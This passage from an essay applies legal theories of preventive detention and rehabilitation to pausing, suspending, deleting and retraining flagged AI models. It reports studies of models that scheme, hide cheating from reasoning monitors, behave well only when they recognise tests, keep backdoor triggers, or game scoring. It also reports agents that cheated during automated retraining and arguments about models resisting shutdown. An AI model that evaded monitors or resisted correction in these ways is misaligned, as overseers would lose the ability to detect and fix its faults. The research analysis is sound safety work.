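American courts accept the third step. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a fine for a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination, and said that nobody has a right to be "wholly free from restraint" at all times. The case does little to support detention, because Jacobson had broken a rule and was only fined. The Court had approved quarantine itself in 1902, and in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) it cited that ruling to show that a state can confine people with an untreatable contagious disease without punishing them.

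The comparison with quarantine makes the argument look easier than it is. Quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, and it ends when the traveler turns out to be healthy. The danger also depends little on his choices, since he might infect a carriage of people while trying not to. A prediction that someone will commit murder is a prediction about a choice, which is why Smilansky thought Algy should have the chance to make that choice.

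Lucia Zedner, a law professor at Oxford, fears that governments have become too comfortable with such predictions. In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, she describes a British law under which someone who intends to commit terrorism can go to prison for life after only buying a map or a railway timetable. She accepts that prevention makes sense, but she doubts that anyone can reliably tell who is dangerous and wants strict limits on any preventive measure that coerces individuals.

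### Detention in the courts

Courts have treated predictions about people's behavior more carefully than predictions about the spread of disease. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much evidence a state needs to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court required more than the ordinary civil standard, which is that a claim is more likely true than not, and the usual standard is now "clear and convincing" evidence. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, because the weaker standard harms patients without making the public safer.

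Leroy Hendricks had been molesting children since 1955 and was about to leave prison after nearly ten years. Kansas had just passed a law allowing the civil commitment of people likely to engage in sexual violence because of a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder. Hendricks admitted that he could not control his urges when under stress. A jury found beyond reasonable doubt that the law applied to him, and in 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his commitment by five votes to four.

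The majority said that a state ordinarily cannot commit someone indefinitely just because the person is dangerous. The state must also prove something, such as a mental illness, that makes the danger hard for the person to control. The Kansas law required past harmful conduct, but only as evidence of the disorder and of what the person would do next. It did not require guilt, and it applied even to people whom a court had acquitted on grounds of insanity. A developer could similarly use the incidents of 2026 as evidence about a set of weights, without deciding whether anyone was to blame for them.

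The leading case on detention before trial is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and said that no bail conditions would make him safe to release. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge may detain a defendant on that ground, but only if he faces one of a list of serious charges. The government must show probable cause that he committed the crime. It must then prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing where he can have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Six of the nine justices held that such detention was regulation, not punishment, and said that predicting crime was not impossible.

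Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that, by the same reasoning, if Congress found that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, much of it at night, it could impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job and call that regulation too. The majority could fairly answer that the Act covers only people already charged with serious crimes, but then the justification depends partly on the charge.

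Marshall also noticed that the government had argued Salerno's co-defendant, Vincent Cafaro, was too dangerous to release, then agreed to release him once he became an informant. A developer may be similarly tempted to change its mind about a flagged model that turns out to be profitable.

### Dangerous agents who can control themselves

The legal scholar Stephen Morse describes a gap between desert and disease. A state may confine people because they deserve it for a crime, or because a disorder makes them dangerous and not responsible for their actions. Neither reason applies to a sane man with a violent temper and a clean record, or to a sane robber who has served his sentence but plans to rob again. Morse is reluctant to let the state detain such people on a prediction, because responsible people can still decide not to do harm. Kansas treated Hendricks as responsible enough for ten years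 in prison and then as too disordered to release, which looks like an attempt to close the gap by broadening the idea of disease.

Alec Walen, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks the state owes it to responsible adults to presume that they will obey the law. This presumption makes them immune from long preventive detention, however dangerous they are predicted to be. Someone convicted of a serious enough crime can forfeit that immunity for a time, so the state may detain him as dangerous even after his punishment ends. Walen makes exceptions for people who cannot be held to account by the threat of punishment, such as enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war protect from prosecution for ordinary fighting.

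Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, who also works on criminal law, models preventive restriction on self-defense. A man who comes at you with a knife has made himself liable to force, and you needn't wait for a court to convict him. She argues that someone who intends serious harm and takes a culpable step toward it likewise loses his claim against preventive restrictions. The step can come earlier than the law of attempts requires, but there has to be one, so a bad character or a high score on a risk test does not by itself make anyone liable.

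Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso defend a theory of incapacitation that does not require wrongdoing. They doubt that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. But we quarantine infectious people who are not to blame for their infection, and they argue that if a serious enough danger justifies this, it can also justify confining a violent person who is not to blame for his violence. Critics object that this would let the state lock up people who have never committed a crime. Pereboom and Caruso accept that this could happen in principle, but they think that unreliable predictions and respect for liberty would rule it out in nearly every real case.

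| View | Enacted wrong needed before long preventive detention | What it implies for the paused model |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | A crime, if the agent is responsible; none if it is not | Depends on whether the model is responsible |
| Walen | A conviction for a serious crime, if the agent is responsible and accountable | No forfeiture, since nobody has convicted it of anything |
| Ferzan | A culpable step toward serious harm | Possibly liable, if it knowingly overstepped in tests that it took to be real |
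| Pereboom and Caruso | None | Liable to restriction if it is dangerous enough |

Morse, Walen and Ferzan object to acting on a forecast because they want to protect *responsible* agents, and nobody has shown that a language model is one. If it is not, those objections largely disappear, and the model is more like the traveler than like the sane man with a temper. This holds even if the model has interests that count morally, because the traveler has them too.

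Walen's presumption makes sense for agents that a threat can influence. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point when it said that people like Hendricks, who cannot control themselves, are unlikely to be deterred by the threat of confinement. The experiment with warnings can therefore also help a developer decide whether to incapacitate a model. If no warning reduces the model's violations, the case for incapacitation is stronger. If warnings work well, the developer has some evidence of self-control and a milder measure than a pause.

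### Limits without desert

A thief deserves only so much punishment for a theft, but the argument for incapacitation rests on danger, so what a person deserves doesn't limit it. An innocent person who will be dangerous all his life could lose his liberty for life, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the whole argument. Any limits on incapacitation have to come from the argument's own premises.

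The second step in the argument is that *nothing else* will protect people. If a milder restriction would do, the additional burden is unjustified, so an authority must use the least restrictive means that is adequate. Suppose the developer in the invented case runs each task in a closed workspace that contains only the files and passwords it needs, and that this blocks 95% of the 300 violations expected each day. If the remaining 15 a day are minor, the developer no longer has a reason for a pause, but it still has one if they include the few violations that could do serious damage. OpenAI found that changing the surrounding software could reduce one dangerous tendency more than a hundredfold, which suggests that developers should at least look for such restrictions first.

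The third step is that the danger must *outweigh* the claim to liberty. The restriction must be proportionate to the risk, which depends on both the probability of the harm and its size. A small chance of a disaster can justify a stricter restriction than a near certainty of a nuisance.

Because danger changes, someone must also keep checking whether it remains. Kansas could hold Hendricks for only a year on one court decision, after which the state had to prove its case again beyond reasonable doubt. He was entitled to immediate release if he became safe. Reviewers can overestimate or underestimate the danger. In 1965 a state hospital discharged Hendricks as "safe to be at large", and he assaulted two more children shortly afterwards.

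The state arguably also owes innocent detainees compensation, because they bear a burden for everyone else's benefit. It pays a farmer for a similar reason when it takes his field for a road. Smilansky uses this argument against theories like Pereboom and Caruso's. If nobody deserves to be in prison, he argues, the state owes prisoners so much compensation that prison would have to be pleasant, and it would then deter hardly anyone.

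It is unclear how a developer could compensate a model. Bradley and Saad consider whether a company could make up for mistreating Emma, the emulated brain in their example, by giving her a great deal of pleasure. They reply, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague and later returns it has still wronged her. This counts against using compensation to excuse a wrong, but a justified quarantine is not a wrong, and compensating the model for it is only fair. Their other reply, that a benefit to one individual does not compensate another, is a bigger problem for developers. If each instance of a model is a separate individual, giving later instances extra running time does not compensate the ones the developer stopped.

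They also deny that Emma's makers could plead self-defense for destroying her. She poses no immediate threat, and any danger she does pose exists because her makers created her knowing the risk. The same objection applies to a developer that pauses its own model, but it does not show that the model should run. A laboratory that carelessly infects a volunteer must still isolate him to protect people who had no part in the mistake, but it owes him better conditions and a more serious search for a cure than it would owe a stranger who arrived already ill.

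### A flag that is usually wrong

Whether a restriction or pause is proportionate depends on how likely the danger is, and people often misjudge that likelihood after a positive test. The 3% forecast concerns frequent violations that the developer can count. For rarer and graver conduct, such as an attempt to escape the developer's control, the developer may have only an alarm that either goes off or doesn't. Suppose that 1% of systems are dangerous in this way, and that the alarm goes off for 90% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 systems, the results are as follows:

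| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. The alarm rarely flags any given harmless system, but there are so many harmless systems that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one. The alarm is still informative, because a flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 15%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%.

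The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of systems are dangerous, and nobody knows the real share. If it were 10%, two thirds of the flags would be right. To show how likely a flag is to be right, a developer has to estimate how common dangerous systems are as well as report the alarm's accuracy.

A court that applied *Addington* could not commit anyone to a hospital on a 15% probability. Health officials might well quarantine a traveler on a lower probability if the disease were deadly and the quarantine short. A pause, at least a brief one, is closer to quarantine in this respect. If a dangerous system would do $50 million of damage over the next two weeks, and pausing any flagged system for those two weeks costs $2 million in lost use, the expected damage from letting a flagged system run is about $7.7 million. The pause is therefore worth its cost, even though it will be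 unnecessary about 85 times in 100. At this level of accuracy, a pause is worthwhile whenever the damage a dangerous system would do during it is more than 6.5 times the cost of the pause.

But the developer also has to consider milder measures. If it could cut off the system's internet access for $300,000 and prevent 90% of the damage, the expected total cost, including the remaining damage, would be about $1.1 million, which is less than for a pause. If the possible damage were more than about $110 million, the remaining 10% would be large enough to make the pause the better choice again. These sums leave out any interest the system itself may have in running, which should count against the pause if it exists.

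A pause also gives the developer time to check whether the flag was right. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will clear about 470 of the 495 harmless systems, but also nine dangerous ones. It will flag about 106 systems again, and 77% of those will be dangerous. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because whatever caused the first test to flag a harmless system may cause the second to do the same. Evidence of another kind, such as an interpretability analysis, would be more useful than repeating the same test.

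Deletion on the first flag would destroy 495 harmless systems along with the 90 dangerous ones, and the harmless ones couldn't be restored if a later test cleared them. It would also add little safety, because a suspended system can't attack anyone either. Deletion only adds protection against someone stealing the stored weights or restarting the systems too soon. A 15% probability that a flagged system is dangerous could justify deletion only if that risk were large, the possible harm were catastrophic and the developer had no better way of securing the weights. Even at 77%, the developer would have to explain why it can't keep the weights in secure storage instead.

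### Suspension and deletion

Alexander and Simon reach a similar conclusion by thinking about rights. They suppose that some future AI systems are legal persons with a fundamental right to continue existing. Deleting such a system would violate that right, but suspending it would not, provided that the developer keeps its weights and whatever else it needs to continue where it left off. Suspension would then restrict only the system's liberty, which the law restricts fairly often.

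Suspending an AI system has no real equivalent in human detention. A prisoner experiences imprisonment and ages during it, whereas a suspended system, according to Alexander and Simon, is like someone in dreamless sleep. If a temporary suspension is enough to protect people, the principle of least restrictive means allows it and rules out deletion. Alexander and Simon think deletion would be hard to justify anyway when the risk is only a prediction.

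Alexander and Simon are too quick to say that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. When a model is resumed after five years, its knowledge may be out of date, newer models may do its work more cheaply, and any projects it had may have become pointless. Suspension is still far milder than deletion, but the harm grows with time, so a developer can't treat a long suspension as harmless. Alexander and Simon themselves accept that permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion.

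For this reason, much of their proposal concerns procedure. When the danger is only predicted, they recommend something like quarantine followed by a review:

- A trusted monitoring system, which is not itself a person, suspends the suspect system quickly once it meets published signs of risk.
- A board of humans and AI persons then decides whether to restart it. An agent whom the system chose in advance speaks for it, because it is unconscious.
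- The board repeats the review at intervals. The government may have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no recent advance in alignment would solve the problem without harming the system's autonomy.

Under Alexander and Simon's scheme, a system that has already done serious harm is suspended first and then tried. The trial requires a higher standard of proof than a review because the penalties could include permanent alteration or deletion, which they would treat as a death sentence. A forecast can be enough to suspend a system temporarily, but it could be destroyed only after a conviction.

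American courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing three things: what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that likelihood, and what the government needs. By that standard, the second test in the example is well worth running. It reduces the share of flags that are mistaken from 85% to about 23%, and because the system is already suspended, there is no emergency to excuse skipping it.

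Alexander and Simon recognize that predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their plan. They list precedents, including software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, no-fly lists and laws like the one in Kansas, and take them as a sign that a fair system is possible. But several of these precedents are controversial for the same reason, so the fact that governments use them doesn't show that they are fair.

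Their guarantee might also make systems easier to switch off. A system that expects deletion has more reason to resist than one that expects to be restarted after a review. This partly answers Kolt's worry that an agent with something to lose will resist shutdown, although the system would have to believe the guarantee.

Anthropic has already made a limited promise of this kind. Alexander and Simon report that in November 2025 it committed to preserve the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons include the welfare of the models. The promise shows that storage is affordable, but it covers only weights and not the state of each running instance, so an agent that the company stops halfway through a task could lose its notes and its place. The promise also may not cover a model that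 the company flags before anyone has used it much, as in the invented case.

Bradley and Saad are skeptical of backups as a remedy for destroying Emma. It is unclear how often her makers would have to save a copy, and nobody can promise that they or their successors will keep the copies forever. They also think that saving more copies may wrongfully create more individuals. Storing a single set of weights avoids most of that last problem, because a developer can store a model without running it.

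Their view of confinement conflicts more sharply with that of Alexander and Simon, who suggest that a quarantined system could sometimes run in a virtual world of its choice if there were no risk of escape. Bradley and Saad think such freedom would not justify the confinement, just as an innocent prisoner is wrongfully imprisoned however much he may do inside. The claim is plausible for prison, which people use mainly for the guilty, but less plausible for quarantine, where everyone is innocent and decent conditions help make the practice acceptable. Bradley and Saad would need to show that Emma's confinement is more like prison. They have some grounds for this, since her makers confine her partly to turn her into a product.

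### The pauses of 2026

Developers in 2026 restricted AI systems on very different evidence. OpenAI quarantined the weights of a research model after its instances had led the attack on Hugging Face. This case is the closest to *Salerno*, because there was strong evidence of serious past acts and an obvious danger of more. Even Ferzan might accept the quarantine if the instances were culpable and the weights, rather than the instances, are the agent that took the step.

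Anthropic's pause of several weeks also followed real incidents, but it applied to unreleased models, and one of the incidents involved Mythos 5. If the paused models were persons, neither Walen nor Ferzan could justify detaining them for what another model had done. But the incidents were evidence that Anthropic's training or safeguards might be faulty, and under the argument from danger that can be enough to justify a pause.

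OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers because of what the model could do and what users might do with it. The decision did not depend on past misbehavior, so it was more like keeping dangerous chemicals in a locked cabinet than detaining someone. It was narrower than a pause, since Astra could still do other work for other customers.

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November burdened its model least, because the model barely existed yet. The objections to preventive detention have almost no force against a decision to start building something later. The burden fell on the company and its customers, and proportionality and review matter for their sake too. Anthropic set the length of the delay and a time for review in advance, but it will decide for itself whether its progress on safety has been good enough. Salerno, by contrast, could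 put his case to a court with no stake in the outcome.

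## Correction by retraining

A pause protects people only while it lasts. A developer that wants to use a flagged model again must either keep it restricted or correct it by changing what it tends to do. In the invented case, one defender of the pause supported it only to gain time for retraining.

Correction seems to depend less on a past wrong than any other aim does. A mechanic replaces worn brakes before anyone crashes, and whether the car deserves it is irrelevant. People are much less comfortable when an authority tries to repair a person, and how uncomfortable they should be depends on the kind of repair.

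### What rehabilitation can mean

Rehabilitation can mean moral education, treatment of a condition, or training in skills and habits. If a man keeps stealing from shops, a chaplain may try to make him see that he is wronging the shopkeepers, a doctor may treat the addiction he steals to pay for, and an instructor may teach him a trade so that he can earn a living.

The doctor and the instructor need only find a defect to justify correction. Doctors prescribe pills for high blood pressure, which the patient already has, to prevent a stroke that is only predicted. Likewise, if the 3% forecast for the paused model is right, something in its weights already makes it open forbidden files in some tasks. Retraining repairs that existing fault, and the forecast is evidence that the fault is there.

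The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in 1984 that punishment should morally educate wrongdoers. She thought harming people was never acceptable, whatever they had done, but that learning to be better was good for them. According to course notes from Pomona College, she objected to a system that only deters because it would treat people like animals that cannot reason. An electric fence keeps a cow in a field, but the cow never learns why it should stay there. Under Hampton's theory, the authorities punish only the guilty, to teach them that their behavior was wrong.

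A judge cannot truthfully give that message to someone who has done nothing. Parents teach children who have never hit anyone that hitting is wrong, but they are giving a lesson, not responding to an offence. So moral education seems to require that a wrong has already been committed only when it takes the form of punishment.

Kaiserman disputes the objection that if we know Algy will speed, we also know that punishing him beforehand will not reform him. He imagines that Algy regularly speeds and sees nothing wrong with it until the police arrest him for a future offence. Society formally censures him, he has to face victims of road accidents, and he comes to believe that speeding is wrong. But he also knows that one day he will be late, talk himself into it and speed again, and he sincerely regrets this. Kaiserman says that if regret can strictly be only about the past, sadness about what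 one is going to do may be just as valuable.

The example is believable, but partly because this Algy has already sped many times. When he meets the victims, he is presumably thinking about those drives as well as the next one. If he had never driven, the police would only be teaching him about driving, which they could do in a classroom instead of a cell. Kaiserman shows that someone can recognize a future wrong as his own, but not that this requires punishment.

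Algy's kind of reform would also be of little use to a developer, because Algy understands that speeding is wrong and still speeds. Developers want fewer violations, so what they call correction is usually closer to treatment or training, even when the training material consists of moral reasons.

### Correction without desert

The best-known argument against treating offenders instead of punishing them is in a 1949 essay by C. S. Lewis. Lewis argued that desert is the only connection between punishment and justice, because the only thing we can ask of a cure is whether it works. A thief who deserves two years in prison goes home after two years, but a thief in treatment is held until the experts say he is cured, which may be never. Public Discourse (2017) raises the same objection to the civil commitment of sexual offenders, the kind of law that kept Leroy Hendricks confined after his prison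 term. It quotes Lewis's complaint that treatment replaces a person who has rights with "a mere object, a patient, a 'case.'"

Herbert Morris, a philosopher and legal scholar, argued along similar lines for a right to be punished. Pomona College's *The Right to Punishment*, another set of course notes, explains his comparison of two ways of controlling behavior. A punishment system respects people's choices by holding them responsible for what they choose to do. A therapy system treats crime as the symptom of a disease. The notes add that, at the extreme, it could "treat" people who have the disease before they have committed any crime. Morris thought that an offender's right to be punished follows from everyone's right to be treated as a person.

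Lewis is right that a cure has nothing to do with desert, but wrong to conclude that a cure therefore can't be unjust. A surgeon who amputates a hand to cure a wart wrongs her patient. The patient's rights, the size of the danger and the availability of milder treatment all limit what a doctor may do, much as they limit quarantine. Desert doesn't guarantee mercy either, since people have defended flogging as deserved. Lewis's practical worry about who applies these limits is harder to answer, because the expert who decides that a patient is cured is often the one who decided that he was ill.

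*Right to Be Punished?* argues that neither of the two main theories of rights supports a right like Morris's. On one theory, a right gives its holder control over what others must do, including the power to waive it. Most prisoners would happily waive a right to be punished, but Morris thought nobody could give it up. On the other theory, rights protect interests, and it is hard to see how prison usually serves the prisoner's. A defender of Morris could make the weaker claim that if the state does something to an offender, it should treat him as someone who made a choice. That seems reasonable, and it is enough to count against forcing treatment on responsible adults because of a forecast about what they will do.

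Both objections apply to retraining if the model is a person or something like one. Lewis's applies to how much the developer changes as well as to how long the retraining takes. Each new test may reveal another fault, and the developer sets the standard, does the retraining and judges the result. The developer could limit itself by deciding beforehand what would count as a cure, for example that the model oversteps in fewer than one long task in 1,000 and its other behavior is unchanged.

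Morris's objection applies only if the model makes choices that others should respect. If it does, retraining it because of a forecast that it will misbehave is the extreme form of the therapy system. Alexander and Simon would presumably agree, since they would permanently alter an AI person only after a conviction at trial. If the model makes no such choices, the developer does it no injustice by treating it as a case to be managed.

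### Two senses of "punishment"

People who train AI models often speak of punishing bad behavior. *Till I can get my satisfaction* borrows a contrast between biologists' and philosophers' ideas of punishment. Biologists count anything that follows a behavior and makes it less common, such as a mild shock when a rat presses a lever. Researchers have done something similar to machines by taking away points or draining their power. In the philosophers' sense, punishment responds to a wrong and condemns it.

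Reinforcement learning, a common way of retraining a model, uses punishment only in the biologist's sense. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects tasks in which the fault might appear.
2. The model attempts each task many times. Its attempts differ because its output is partly random.
3. A person, a program or another model gives each attempt a score.
4. An algorithm works out how to adjust each of the model's weights slightly so that attempts with higher scores become more likely and those with lower scores less likely.
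5. The developer repeats this many times and then tests the new weights on tasks that it did not use in training.

If the paused model makes 100 attempts and oversteps in three of them, the developer might give those three a score of 0 and the others a score of 1. Many algorithms compare each score with the average, here 0.97. The violations are 0.97 below average and the other attempts are 0.03 above it, so the algorithm pushes strongly against each violation and slightly in favor of each of the other attempts.

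The "punishment" is therefore just a below-average score. If all 100 attempts obeyed the rules but one was a little clumsy and scored 0.9, the algorithm would also make that attempt less likely, even though clumsiness isn't wrongdoing. The score isn't usually included in the text the model reads. The developer uses it to calculate new weights after the attempt is over, so the instance that opened the file receives no message about what it did.

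A developer can also retrain a model without scores by having it imitate examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Neither this nor reinforcement learning requires that the model has harmed anyone or is guilty of anything. But reinforcement learning does need the bad behavior to occur in the practice tasks, because the algorithm can't lower the score of something that never happens. A fault that appears once in 200,000 messages is therefore hard to correct with reinforcement learning unless the developer finds situations that bring it out more often.

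### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty can also teach a model to comply only where it would be caught. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, compare training to a speed camera. Drivers slow down before the camera and speed up after it because they are fined only if they are caught. Training likewise penalizes a violation only when the scoring detects it, so it cannot favor a model that always complies over one that complies only where violations would be detected.

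Sometimes it favors the second kind. In a set of 100 practice tasks, for example, ten might require opening a forbidden file. The scoring program would detect the violation in six of those ten and miss it in four. Each completed task earns one point, and each detected violation subtracts five points.

| How the model behaves | Points | Points if an honest "I can't do this" also earns one |
|---|---|---|
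| Always obeys | 90 | 100 |
| Opens a file only when the program would miss it | 94 | 100 |
| Opens a file whenever that completes the task | 70 | 70 |

The sneaky model does best in the middle column. In the last column, the developer also rewards honest failure, which reduces what Baum and colleagues call "goal pressure", the reward for completing tasks. This removes the sneaky model's advantage without giving the honest model one. Baum and colleagues therefore think that lower goal pressure makes violations rarer but never rules them out.

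The sneaky model can do this only if it knows which violations the program would miss. If it can't tell, each forbidden file brings one point and an expected penalty of three, so it does better by obeying. A developer can therefore weaken the argument considerably by making its checks hard to predict. Baum and colleagues reply that agents can often tell whether they are being observed, and can sometimes avoid it. They also point out that a large enough gain outweighs any penalty. In the example, a task worth more than three points would justify the risk even to a model that couldn't predict the checks.

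Concealment can also affect the evidence developers rely on. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalized an agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning, which made later faults harder to find.

They claim only that training gives no assurance that a model isn't sneaky, not that every trained model is. They also say that no behavioral test can settle the matter, because nobody can observe what a model does when unobserved. That is true of a model that recognizes tests. But if a model can't tell simulated traffic from real traffic, as GPT-5.2 apparently could not, its behavior in simulated traffic is good evidence of how it behaves in real traffic. For rules that no gain should override, Baum and colleagues recommend making violations impossible, which is a form of incapacitation.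 A developer could combine this with retraining by keeping the forbidden files out of the model's workspace.

### Whether the fault is gone

AI developers need to know whether retraining works. Prison reformers faced a similar question about rehabilitation programs in the 1970s, when many criminologists lost confidence that these programs reduced reoffending. Developers can test retraining much faster, and some of the results are encouraging.

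In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the retraining. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small models, including deception, power seeking and going along with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor and checked its score on several tests, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. Each fault also had a test that the agents never saw. On all ten of these hidden tests, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better than the original model.

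The best methods also reduced the faults in almost all of the conversations that the automated auditing tool Petri used to provoke them. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A developer that retrains a model on the test that flagged it may therefore do little more than raise the model's score on that test.

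In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 examples, the retrained version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model better at recognizing tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests. The result is good evidence that a modest amount of retraining can improve behavior that testers know how to measure. But the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer of long-running agents would probably want to do next.

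Later training can change how a model responds to tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that during training to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. It also warns that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then become hidden if the model stops writing down its plans or describes them in innocent terms.

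Test recognition also makes it hard to judge the best-known attempt to train models not to scheme. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had taught o3 to reason from written rules against covert action. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Baum and colleagues describe the gains as entangled with the model's improved recognition of tests. If o3 had learned to behave only when it recognized a test, and otherwise still misbehaved 13% of the time, it would have needed to recognize about 97% of the tests to reach 0.4%. That rate may be realistic, since GPT-5.2 recognized traditional evaluations almost every time. The training may have worked very well, but we can't determine how well from the drop in covert actions alone.

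Researchers can test whether a model behaves well because it recognizes evaluations by interfering with that recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations but often recognized that it was being evaluated. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. The paper suggests that awareness, not genuine alignment, had produced the improvement. But an increase in misbehavior shows only that awareness explained part of the good behavior. Awareness would explain all of the improvement only if misbehavior returned to its earlier level.

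Retraining can also leave faults that appear only in response to triggers unrelated to tests. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that models with deliberately planted triggers could keep their bad behavior through the safety training of the time. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that nobody had planted. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which makes such models misbehave in unrelated conversations too. To correct this, they retrained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The retrained models did well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding tasks, for example when told to give the answer as a piece of Python text.

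Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip. These faults were artificial, and the researchers note that such repairs often reduce misbehavior even when the trigger is present. Still, a developer should test a retrained model on tasks that resemble the training that caused the fault. If the paused model learned to look for passwords during practice tasks that rewarded finishing by any means, the new tests should include similar tasks.

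*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly. It reports that safety training can leave a model less safe than before, and it criticizes tests that record only whether a model refuses or complies, because they ignore whether it stayed within its authority. It argues that training can teach only a superficial substitute for restraint unless the input specifies what the model is authorized to do. That may be true of AISI's agents, whose instructions did not specifically rule out manipulating people. The objection is weaker in the invented case, where the instructions put the files and passwords off limits, so the model has the information it needs.

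Handing retraining over to AI agents brings another risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the agents' work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer confident in a model it has failed to fix. Partly to avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure. A monitor still caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried. In most of these cases, the agents reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the cheating became a reported result, but a developer should not let the agents that repair a model also decide whether it is fit to run.

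### Correction or replacement

Retraining is supposed to change the model, but one could also say that it replaces the model with another. Unlike medical treatment, which leaves one patient, cured or not, retraining can leave two sets of weights, because the developer can keep the old ones. The developer could then say that it corrected the model, or that it suspended the model and built a very similar one.

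Many philosophers think that someone remains the same person as long as enough of their memories, beliefs and character carry over. By that standard, ordinary retraining looks like correction. If the paused model's rate of overstepping fell from 3% to 0.3% and little else changed, it would have changed less than a man who gives up drinking. But the amount of training doesn't reliably show how much a model has changed. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training models to write insecure code, a narrow task, altered how they answered questions about almost anything. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that models can learn conditional personas, so that an apparently trivial cue brings out a completely different character. If so, it may be unclear which character the developer was trying to correct.

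Whether the model that obeys after retraining is the old one or its successor affects what the developer has to justify, but not the safety of users. Bradley and Saad allow that Emma, their emulated person, might survive having her memory erased, but they think that her makers destroy someone when they delete a copy of her. Similarly, a developer that retrains a model and then erases the old weights has made two decisions, and the reasons for retraining don't automatically justify the deletion. Keeping the old weights also lets the developer undo a correction that made things worse.

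### Whether altering values wrongs the system

If the model is a moral patient, changing what it values might wrong it even if it survives the change. Bradley and Saad describe what happens to Emma as brainwashing. When she begins to think that humans should not dominate AI systems, her makers delete the belief. They repeatedly make her feel stress or fear when she has thoughts they don't want, until she stops having them, and they adjust her so that her new values feel like her own. She might then agree to all of it if asked, but Bradley and Saad say that consent is worthless when earlier deception and brainwashing produced it.

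Emma's case contains several wrongs, and retraining need not involve all of them. Nobody knows whether a low score causes a language model anything like fear, and a developer could tell the model what it intends to change and why. But the developer could still be accused of bypassing the model's own reasoning. A friend who persuades someone to stop reading other people's letters gives him a reason he can weigh, while a surgeon who removes his curiosity in his sleep does not. Training a model to reason from written rules is perhaps a little closer to persuasion, but the algorithm still changes the model's weights whether or not the model finds the rules convincing.

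Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects to the purpose of retraining as well as the method. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He thinks that we should not in general design AI *persons*, with moral standing like ours, to be either. A person with self-respect will sometimes refuse what others want, and may even rebel if they oppress her badly enough. He says that a world of AI persons delighted to serve would be the ethical equivalent of a world with a master race and willing slaves. Ethical Systems' *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence* makes a gentler comparison with children, whose values each generation should not try to control too closely.

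These arguments count against making a model servile, but they give much less reason not to correct the paused model. A person with self-respect still doesn't read her colleagues' files or use their passwords without permission. Parents who let their children choose their own politics may still teach them not to steal. A model that resists being switched off is a harder case, because a developer might consider the resistance a dangerous fault, while Schwitzgebel considers it self-respect.

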